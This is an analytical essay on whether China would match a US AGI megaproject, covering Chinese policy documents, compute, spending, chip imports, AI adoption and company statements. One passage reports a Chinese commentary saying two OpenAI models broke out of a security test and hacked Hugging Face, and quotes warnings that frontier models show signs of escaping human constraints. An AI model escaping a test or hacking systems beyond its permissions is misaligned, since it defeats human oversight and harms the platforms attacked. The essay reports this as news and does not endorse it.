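
By 2027, China aims to achieve "broad and deep integration" of AI with all six areas and to raise the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents above 70%. By 2030, it aims for that rate to exceed 90% and for the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth. By 2035, it aims to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, but it sets no numerical target for this goal.

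The 70% and 90% figures measure the uptake of certain products, including terminals and agents, though people often misreport them as shares of the economy that will run on AI. A terminal is a device for using digital services, and the State Council's examples include cars, phones, computers, robots and wearables. An agent is software that carries out tasks for its user. An official English summary, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), also describes the targets as product uptake.

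Even on the correct reading, the targets are vague. The State Council did not say whether the rate is a share of people, households, companies or devices, or what counts as a "new generation" terminal. If a phone with a built-in AI assistant qualifies, ordinary phone replacement would take China much of the way to 70%, even if factories did not change how they operate.

The six areas and two numerical targets don't mention AGI, but the provisions on research leave room for it. The State Council wants stronger basic AI theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration", which means backing several approaches at once. It asks scientists to explore AI's "uncharted territories", a phrase close to one Xi used in 2018.

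The initiative also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". The cluster technology would help a Chinese AGI program more than anything else in the initiative, because a developer needs such clusters to train the largest models. But the same provision includes the goal of a computing supply that is cheap and accessible to all, which is the opposite of what a program to match a US megaproject would need.

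The provisions on open source also fit a policy of diffusion better than a race to AGI. Under them, universities should give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and count such work toward professors' achievements, and developers should build projects with international influence. A government trying to reach AGI first and keep the advantage would have little reason to reward its best researchers for publishing their work.

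### The Five-Year Plan and the translation problem

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2026, contains the clearest mention of AGI in national policy. In Qian's translation, it calls on the country to encourage work on several kinds of AI and "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence calls for the "parallel advancement of general-purpose large models" and models for particular industries, with valuable applications driving their improvement.

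The planners use *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the first sentence and *tongyong da moxing*, general-purpose large models, in the second. The first term makes more sense as a reference to something nobody has built yet. Otherwise, the planners would be asking researchers to find a route to something Chinese companies were already selling, and then asking for more of it under another name. Qian concludes that readers could safely take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but not in 2026.

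Even so, it is unclear what the planners hope to build. Alongside AGI, they list multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (in which many agents cooperate). They could have in mind a system that is much broader than today's language models but still falls short of an expert human. Luong's warning that Chinese documents use the phrase for broadly capable AI still fits the older texts well, and it might fit this one.

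Chinese writers who clearly mean AGI often have a different kind of system in mind than American labs do. Zhu Songchun runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two national ministries back. In a July 2026 speech reported in Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* (2026), he called it a mistake to equate large language models with AGI and criticized the belief that more computing power and data will be enough to produce intelligence. The AGI he describes would set its own goals, learn through a body and act on internal values.

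State media have started to use the term more precisely too. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry-ministry center, made the meaning clear in a *Guangming Daily* essay (2026) by putting "AGI" after the Chinese phrase. He argued that society needs "governable" generality, because an AGI that nobody could trace or correct would only spread risk more widely. In a January 2026 dialogue in *People's Daily*, the commentator Peng Fei distinguished AGI, which people were discussing enthusiastically, from superintelligence. *China Daily* published the English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

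AGI still has a small place in the plan, and Qian notes that the executive summary does not mention it. The plan's framing passage on digital technology, which Yang Jianlei quotes in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* (2026), promises to "deepen and expand" AI+ and to exploit China's data, its complete industrial system and its many places to apply AI. The plan's verb for AGI, "explore", is weaker because officials can satisfy it by funding some research, while the adoption targets have dates and percentages.

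Yang's article also shows that a Party writer can invoke the whole-nation system without proposing a race. He says the system can concentrate resources and protect long, risky basic research, and he admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. He calls AI a "production tool" and proposes giving up the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, and letting the problems of Chinese industry drive better models and chips.

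### Xi's speech and the "intelligence explosion"

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He called for open innovation, safety and control, respect among civilizations, and better global governance, according to a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal (2026). He also said AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. A Central Party School scholar repeated that line in *Guangming Daily* in August.

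Taken at face value, the line about a solo rules out a national race to AGI. It also suits China's interests, because a country with fewer advanced chips than its rival gains from sharing. But Beijing may not share everything. While Xi promoted open-source models to the developing world, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced ones (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*).

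Xi also compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website wrote that making it fast meant mastering the core technologies, supporting industry and finding more uses for AI. The commentator gave AI+ as the example, citing robots that work on production lines and inspect hazardous sites. For this commentator at least, speed had little to do with reaching AGI before the Americans.

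On safety, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI "always under human control". Officials and scholars have since repeated the sentence almost word for word, which is a fair sign that it has become the official line. In December 2026 the head of a provincial academy based a *People's Daily* article on it, proposing audits of high-risk systems and clear legal responsibility.

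Chinese opinion on extreme risks shifted more. The July commentary that listed Xi's four requests was mainly about two OpenAI models that had broken out of a security test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its writer treated loss of control as a real risk, blamed America's market-led approach and rejected any halt to development. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China rejected the "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist thought Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

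On November 16, by contrast, Qing Yuan wrote in a *Qiushi* article on global AI governance (2026) that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

The Chinese phrase for this explosion, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers took it that way. The context favors the stronger meaning. Qing Yuan had already described advanced agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution, and it would be odd to connect a mere burst of progress with human survival.

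Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organization, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Others may read it as only the journal's own view. The sentence comes at the end of a long paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan proposes shared safety tools, flexible rules that leave industry room to experiment, and early cooperation on uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Such a slow start suggests that Qing Yuan does not think an intelligence explosion is close.

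The article still bears on whether China would match a US megaproject, because belief in an intelligence explosion could make coming second look ruinous. Qing Yuan presents such an explosion as a danger to everybody and never as a contest that a country could win. A leader who accepted the warning might start a Chinese program for fear of American control. The leader might equally press Washington for limits, arguing that a Chinese explosion would be no safer than an American one.

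### One strategy or two priorities

Jamestown reads this record as evidence that Beijing has combined AGI and AI adoption in a single state strategy. Jamestown calls them "not competing priorities but mutually reinforcing pillars of strategy". Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China technology it controls and a path to AGI.

Chinese governments had been paying for work labeled AGI for years before ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that nobody in the leadership felt AGI coming. Zhu's institute dates from 2020, three years before the Politburo used the term. In 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions that drew more than 120 companies and 300 teams, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who settled there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software center in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a program that divided AGI into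 subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

Jamestown argues that people who call Chinese policy pragmatic overlook how the whole-nation system works. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. An adoption policy can therefore be part of an AGI policy, because companies that sell AI to factories earn money and gather data that they can use to build better models.

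ChinaTalk's contributors see a weaker commitment. The 2025 debate ends by siding with the Skeptic on government policy: "There's no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push". Qian, writing after the Five-Year Plan, takes the official interest in AGI more seriously but still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for believing that transformative AI is probably only years away and acting accordingly.

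Qian explains much of Jamestown's evidence differently. She says scientists who want to build AGI present their work as a contribution to AI+, because that is what officials fund, and some of their language then appears in national plans. For example, the plan's pairing of general and industry-specific models closely resembles a route to AGI that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024. She thinks officials probably support robots because they are worried about a shrinking workforce.

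Sheehan gives a similar account of the leadership in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). He says Americans respond to every AI breakthrough or accident by asking whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders don't start from the conclusion that it is. He says Xi sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries.

Jamestown argued in 2025 that AGI was becoming an explicit policy goal, and within months AGI appeared in the Five-Year Plan, China's most important planning document. But the plan's wording weakens some of Jamestown's earlier evidence. Jamestown had treated a June 2025 industry-ministry order to develop general-purpose large models as proof that AGI was at the core of industrial strategy, and it had called the AI+ goals for agents and models a benchmark for "applied AGI". If planners distinguish general-purpose models from AGI, these policies were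 about ordinary, commercially useful AI.

ChinaTalk's reading fits the documents better overall. It explains why the State Council set deadlines for phones and agents, while the planners only called for exploring AGI. Jamestown is right that AGI and adoption can support each other to some extent. Officials can easily endorse both on paper, but the documents don't establish which takes priority if there isn't enough compute for both.

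China's likely response to an American announcement depends on which reading is right. If Jamestown is right, Beijing already has the institutions and the ambition, and matching the US project would mean shifting resources within an existing strategy. If Qian is right, somebody would first have to convince the leadership that AGI is close and worth the sacrifice. She also expects that if China did decide to race, it would not rush to copy the American plan of having software improve itself. A Chinese crash program might put much of its money into robots and physical training grounds, and foreign analysts looking only for one huge data center could mistake it for more industrial policy.

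### Secrecy, belief and provocation

Governments publish plans in order to coordinate thousands of officials, companies and universities. A secret program would need to instruct far fewer people, so the lack of any public mention is weak evidence that no such program exists. It is stronger evidence against a program too large to hide.

Readers who rely on these documents can miss even published work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that learns from its own use of tools. The system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Many Americans would call that an early form of recursive self-improvement. As Qian points out, the institute described the work in terms of agents and AI+ adoption targets and did not use that phrase. A search for mentions of AGI would have missed it.

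Public statements are also poor evidence of what officials privately believe. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. He could have said this whether or not Beijing is racing. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes it as a sign that Beijing isn't, while the Believer takes it as a way to avoid alarming Washington.

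The US has not started an AGI megaproject, so Chinese officials wrote none of these documents in response to one. The Five-Year Plan runs to 2030, but the leadership could revise its position sooner. The State Council issued the AI+ opinions between two five-year plans, and it could replace "explore" with a deadline and a lead agency whenever the Politburo decided to.

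## What spending, chips and adoption figures show

Figures for investment, computing power and AI adoption are better evidence of China's priorities than official documents, because money and chips are scarce. They also indicate how much Beijing could put into matching a US AGI megaproject.

### The gap in spending

Most AI investment in both countries is capital expenditure, or capex, which here means company spending on data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment. Forecasts from Moody's, a credit-rating agency, allow the fairest comparison because they cover the same kind of company in the same year. Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. It expects the six major American hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud and data-center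 businesses, to spend more than $785 billion.

785 ÷ 140 = 5.6

The American companies are therefore spending five to six times as much, though both totals include some spending unrelated to AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds a similar ratio for AI infrastructure alone. Rhodium, an American research firm, expects Chinese capital spending on it to double from 2025 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) this year, compared with about $800 billion of data-center investment in the United States.

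The gap was wider a year ago. Rhodium estimated that American data-center investment in 2025 was about ten times China's, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. But China may not keep catching up. Moody's forecasts that in 2027 the Chinese companies will spend $165 billion and the American companies nearly $1 trillion, about six times as much. Rhodium's forecast for China is higher, at $193 billion.

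Other comparisons give very different ratios because they measure different things. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) compares private AI investment, *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (Huxiu, 2026) compares annualized revenue from AI models, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares data center power capacity.

| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
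|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' capex, 2026 (Crowdfund Insider) | $785 billion | $140 billion | 5.6 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stan) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| AI model revenue, 2026 (Huxiu) | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $10.7 billion (all models) | 10 |
| Data-center capacity, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 2.3 |

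The figure of 23 greatly understates China's strength because it leaves out large companies' own budgets, which fund most Chinese AI spending. The 2.3 figure includes ordinary data centers with few AI chips, so it overstates China's strength.

Multiyear totals cause similar confusion. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on a national network of data centers, with at least 80% domestic chips. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, pointed out that officials had already given that figure in January 2025 and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year over five years.

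### What became of two promises

Two announcements in early 2025 seemed to support the idea that China was racing to build AGI. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, and the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of AI financing over five years.

To meet its pledge at an even pace, Alibaba would have had to spend 127 billion yuan a year. It invested 126 billion in the year to March 2026, BOFIT reports. Spending then sped up, to 67.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, and 50.5 billion in the quarter after that, according to CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). The total is 244 billion yuan, or 64% of the pledge in half the time, if the pledge period began in April 2025 and all of Alibaba's capital expenditure counts toward it. The spending has hurt Alibaba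 financially. Its profit fell 75% in the April–June quarter, and it later sold about $10.2 billion of new shares.

The Bank of China's money is harder to trace. The bank promised loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials. ChinaTalk's Skeptic predicted at the time that cautious state banks would not bet on AGI. Rhodium Group's later findings are consistent with that prediction. Chinese AI firms rely heavily on bank loans, but Rhodium expects any bigger state-led push to favor chipmakers over the labs that build frontier models.

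### How much compute China has

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second at peak. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggled chips and capacity rented from Western clouds, and estimated that China had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not seen that number, estimated that China's AI workloads needed 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and its author warned that both could be wrong.

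Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The research group Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's compute, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than 60% of the total ChinaTalk found for all of China. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated that the US had about six times as much compute as China.

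There is less evidence on how much of China's compute sits in large clusters. Epoch's data from March 2025, quoted on the website *US vs China*, listed American clusters with 850,000 H100-equivalents and Chinese ones with 110,000, but the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity. More recently, Everlyn and colleagues found that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data-center capacity, a large share for one company, but one spread over many rented buildings.

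### Scattered chips and belief in AGI

ChinaTalk's Skeptic saw the scattering of China's AI chips as a sign that few people there believed in AGI. China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, yet nobody was building one. The chips were spread across many small clusters, many of them underused. The Skeptic argued that anyone with money who was convinced AGI was imminent would have gathered the chips together. The Believer replied that Chinese companies would build such clusters if export controls did not prevent them from getting the chips.

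China's system of government scatters chips anyway, so the Skeptic's inference was weaker than it looked. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (*American Affairs*, 2026) describes how provinces compete for AI companies. Local governments offer vouchers that typically cover 30–60% of the cost of renting compute, and provinces that want money from national funds usually have to add their own. An official who has won a data center for his province has little reason to give up its chips, whatever he thinks about AGI.

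Reports of empty data centers don't show much either, because the empty halls may have been built for ordinary servers rather than AI. Everlyn and colleagues explain that the industry grew up serving many small customers, which left China with high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time.

Chinese companies' spending in 2026 showed commitment to AI, but ordinary demand could explain most of it. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together generated 170 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, then spent so much that the figure fell to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese users consumed about 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. A company would need many more chips to meet this demand even if it never expected AGI.

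The Skeptic's argument is still somewhat persuasive about the state, which has not pooled the country's chips. In November 2026, a Party publication warned against data centers without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). A government planning an enormous training run would have a use for their spare capacity.

### How far behind China's models are

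Most of the experts consulted for *Inside China's mind on AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), say Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, though the article adds that nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap. *US vs China* reports that the Stanford AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. Rhodium analysts judge the two sides to be at parity in models in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), even though America and its allies dominate chips and cloud computing.

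This evidence covers only released models, so it would understate the American lead if American labs had much stronger unreleased ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that distillation from American models may explain some of China's success, alongside real improvements in efficiency. A megaproject that kept its best model secret would make distillation much harder, and the American lead could grow.

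### The H200 as a test

In 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, ending a ban on those exports. The change comes close to testing whether China favors AI applications by choice or because it lacks the chips for anything else. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but it is especially useful for training, and no Chinese chip yet matches it. If the chip shortage was all that held China back, Beijing should have welcomed the change.

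Instead, Beijing restricted imports. In July 2026, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing was then preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first approved deliveries came in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

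By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large shipments to the mainland, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Weak demand did not cause the buildup, since the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

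An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would add 22% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. A government that expected AGI within a year or two and wanted to build it first would be very unlikely to leave them there.

But the import limits hold back adoption too, because hospitals and factories could also use models that run on H200s. Beijing has put domestic chipmaking ahead of both. Its exceptions were for training, and it wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). This is slight evidence against the view that Beijing cares only about applications, but Chinese chips also handle inference better than training, so it may just be a practical way to divide the work.

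The H200 limits are also consistent with a patient attempt to reach AGI. If Chinese leaders expect the contest to last ten years, they may accept slower progress now to get chips that Washington can't cut off. They have reason to worry about a cutoff, since the United States closed a loophole in November 2026 that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have since begun moving part of their planned 2027 Nvidia spending to domestic suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). The limits are therefore good evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI very soon, but only weak evidence about whether it wants AGI eventually.

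### Constraint or preference

The answer differs for companies and the state. Chinese companies are short of both chips and money. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capex trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese hyperscalers have traditionally spent 50–75% of their capex on foreign chips. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models," and Stan reports that revenue from AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's financing report, expects finance to be a bigger obstacle than chips in the long run.

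The state has more choice, and with the H200 limits it has chosen to make the shortage worse for now. Brookings attributes China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots to both necessity and policy. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests that Chinese leaders may have sincerely judged that the lasting benefits of AI will come from using it widely. But the essay also says the central government hasn't yet committed to any one approach, so the preference seems less firm.

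A commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin Global (July 2026) warned that China's AI investment was sputtering and that the country risked falling behind. It argued that private companies invest less than they should because much of AI's value goes to the wider economy. This reasoning supports more public funding, though not necessarily for AGI.

An American megaproject could persuade Beijing that speed now matters more than self-reliance, though it would not ease the companies' constraints. The first sign of such a shift would probably be the release of the H200s from Hong Kong.

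### How widely China uses AI

Chinese officials set numerical targets for AI adoption. The industry ministry's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* calls for 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical applications by 2027, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. Independent measures of AI use are less complete.

| Measure | Figure | What it covers |
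|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users (Everlyn and colleagues) | 345 million a month | ByteDance's Doubao only |
| Tokens used in China (Huxiu) | 140 trillion a day, March 2026 | National total from the National Data Administration |
| Popular models (VandeHei) | 5 of the top 6 are Chinese | Developers who use OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models |
| Industrial robots (VandeHei) | More than half of the world's new ones, 2024 | Robots installed that year |

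Doubao's users amount to about a quarter of China's population, but someone who asks it for one recipe a month counts as much as someone who works with it all day. Token counts measure volume, and an agent can use a huge number of tokens rereading a long file without doing anything valuable. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement and use no modern AI.

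Business surveys are a closer measure of what AI+ is meant to achieve. An American think tank's survey of 1,181 Chinese and American firms found China's AI impressive in the physical world (Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). That fits the robot figures, but strength in robotics does not show that AI is widely used in offices, clinics and small firms.

Low revenue suggests that a lot of Chinese AI use is casual or very cheap. Huxiu reports that Doubao has more than 200 million users a day and earns less than 1 million yuan from them, mostly in shopping commissions. Low prices explain part of the revenue gap with America. Most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for 4 to 50 cents, while the best Claude models cost $2 to $4.

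Despite these reservations, Chinese people and companies now use a lot of compute. If Beijing diverted chips to a crash program, hundreds of millions of people might notice their chatbots getting slower or worse. A matching program would therefore be more disruptive and harder to hide than it would have been in 2024.

### Can China pay for AI+?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks AI adoption in China will fall short for lack of money. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), whose title repeats the common misreading of the AI+ targets, he compares AI+ with Internet+, China's campaign to spread internet services in the 2010s. Under Internet+, Beijing announced its goals, and local governments and private investors paid for thousands of attempts, some of which succeeded. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016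 to 48% in 2017.

Singer argues that this formula needs venture capital, which has become scarce. Funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025. AI also needs more patient investors than food delivery did, because it has to be adapted to each setting. A hospital, for example, needs months or years of development to fit a model to its procedures, its computers and the law. Singer expects slow growth and local government debt to prevent the state from filling the gap.

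The venture figures are less dramatic over a longer period. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) shows AI deals peaking at $23.3 billion in 2021, falling to $7.8 billion in 2023 and recovering to $10–11 billion in both 2024 and 2025. Singer also cites a quarterly funding total of $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. That figure probably covers all industries, since AI deals averaged only about $2 billion a quarter in 2023.

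The best reply to Singer is that AI+ doesn't depend mainly on venture capital. Large companies are spending more than ten times as much on AI infrastructure as venture investors put into AI startups, and a hospital can rent a model from one of these companies or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The state is also contributing through a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund and local funds, such as a $13 billion fund that Hangzhou is developing. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that Beijing used state capital in a similar way for solar panels and electric cars. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in two years, but on this view many failures are part of how the policy works.

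Private investors also returned. In May 2026, the startups Moonshot and StepFun were raising large sums, and DeepSeek was sounding out investors at a valuation of about 300 billion yuan, according to Global Neighbours. Investors have since become less enthusiastic, and by November the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, had fallen 43% from late July.

Singer was therefore probably wrong to treat venture capital as the deciding factor, but his hospital example still holds. Most of the new money pays for chips, data centers and models, not the work of adapting a model to a hospital's records, so AI+ could easily disappoint even with plenty of funding.

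### What a concentrated program could use

China could probably supply the electricity for a matching project, even though its less efficient chips would need more power. It will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, according to a BloombergNEF estimate that VandeHei cites. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in less than a year, Everlyn and colleagues report. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents used 1.9 gigawatts, which is 8% of China's present data-center capacity.

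The quickest source of chips would be the stock in Hong Kong. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 600,000 H200s would need about 0.67 gigawatts, or seven of those 100-megawatt sites. Beijing could approve the imports in days and have the chips running within about a year, or sooner if it took over suitable buildings.

That would be a serious program by 2025 standards. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training that year and the rest to serve customers. A state laboratory with no customers could use all 600,000 chips for research and training, about 70% of what OpenAI could devote to that work at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's compute quadrupled during 2025. If American compute kept growing at close to that rate, the Chinese program would be far behind by the time it opened.

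Beijing could also requisition chips from Chinese companies. To match OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, it would need 63% of the 2.7 million chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. Some of that compute belongs to Western cloud companies, so Beijing could not take it. The rest is spread across many sites and uses different types of chips, which engineers would struggle to combine for one training run. Moving the chips might take months, and Chinese companies would lose much of the compute they use to serve customers.

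A larger program would have to wait for Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to start mass production of its V900 chip in early 2027 and says the chip is three times as powerful as its current one. CFi.CN reports that Alibaba's managers told investors the company's own chips would then be able to support training very large models. The managers had an incentive to sound confident, since the investors were worried about export controls. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company may scale back its plan for 20 gigawatts of data centers until its own chips ship.

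Washington would probably accompany a megaproject with tighter, strictly enforced controls. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, such controls would increase the American lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030, the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chipmaking expanded slowly, but only 5 times if it expanded quickly.

Money would be a problem for China mainly if it tried to match the full scale of American spending. AI will account for only 1.5–2% of China's total investment by 2027, according to Huxiu. Matching American spending, which is about six times China's, would raise that share to roughly 10%. *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, published by China Banking News, reports the Chinese writer Cheng's argument that the state's power to direct credit is one of China's main advantages in AI. But *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (Wright, 2026) finds that the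 country's financial and fiscal systems are becoming steadily less effective at supporting growth. Beijing could probably still fund a matching effort for a few years by diverting money from other uses, but it would have trouble getting enough chips for the first year or two.

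## What Chinese AI companies say, build and release

A crash program would need researchers as well as chips, and many of those researchers work at a few companies that already describe AGI as their purpose. If the companies mean it, the state could start with teams that want to do the work, but it would have fewer such teams if the companies are mostly addressing investors.

### Stated aims and commercial motives

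Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, made the boldest claim when he told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. In the same speech he promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan Alibaba had already pledged, and the company's shares rose sharply that day.

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Zhipu (also called Z.ai), told his staff in July 2026 that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term profit, under a plan called Touch High. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. His priorities included long engineering projects, agents that organize their own work, and training in which AI systems produce new knowledge by playing against each other. He also wanted safety controls that grow with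 the models' abilities.

Qian reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has named his lab's three bets on AGI as mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. Yan Junjie of MiniMax says AGI is inherently multimodal, though his Chinese peers regard MiniMax as a purely commercial company. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, quoting a conversation with his company's model Kimi, said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

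Other prominent figures think AGI is the wrong goal for China. Gong Ke, dean of the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies, says bringing AI to everyone matters more than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, contrasts China's practical development problems with what he sees as an American search for answers about human and superhuman existence. According to Qian, many Chinese researchers on AI governance believe that only DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, is really pursuing AGI.

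Both camps have a commercial interest in their positions. Huawei makes chips and networks for Chinese industry, so it earns money when factories adopt AI, no matter who builds the best model. Zhipu benefits when investors believe in its ambitions. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June investors valued it at more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars, according to 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). Its model platform had annualized revenue of 1.7 billion yuan in March. The valuation was about 500 times that revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect the company to become much bigger.

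The timing of Tang's letter also fits a commercial motive. He sent it three days after the first group of restricted shareholders became free to sell. Jiang (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* that Zhipu's shares held up on the next trading day while others fell.

But Tang has also said things a promoter would avoid. Two days after the listing, he told the January summit that the gap with American labs might still be widening, because most American models were closed and Chinese excitement about open releases hid the difference. His lab paused two successful lines of research in 2019 to work on large models, years before ChatGPT made them popular, and that is better evidence of conviction than any letter to staff.

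Another reason Qian takes the talk of AGI seriously is that many company founders, academics and state-affiliated scientists describe a similar design for it, despite their different interests.

### Building AGI through a body

Many Chinese scientists who want AGI doubt that a language model alone can get there. Qian describes their alternative as a closed loop. A robot clearing a table shows how it would work:

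1. A multimodal model takes in speech, images and touch together. It connects the instruction "clear the table" with the glass in front of the robot.
2. A world model predicts what each possible action would do. A reasoning chatbot plans by searching through steps expressed in language, while a world model simulates physical results. It might predict that the glass will tip over if the robot pushes it near the rim.
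3. The robot acts. The glass is wet, so it slides instead of tipping.
4. The surprise becomes training data. The developers' software updates the model, and the robot tries again with better predictions.

Wu supports such a loop, arguing that existing data, however vast, contain only what people have already expressed, and that a machine that learns from its own actions could go beyond that. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world.

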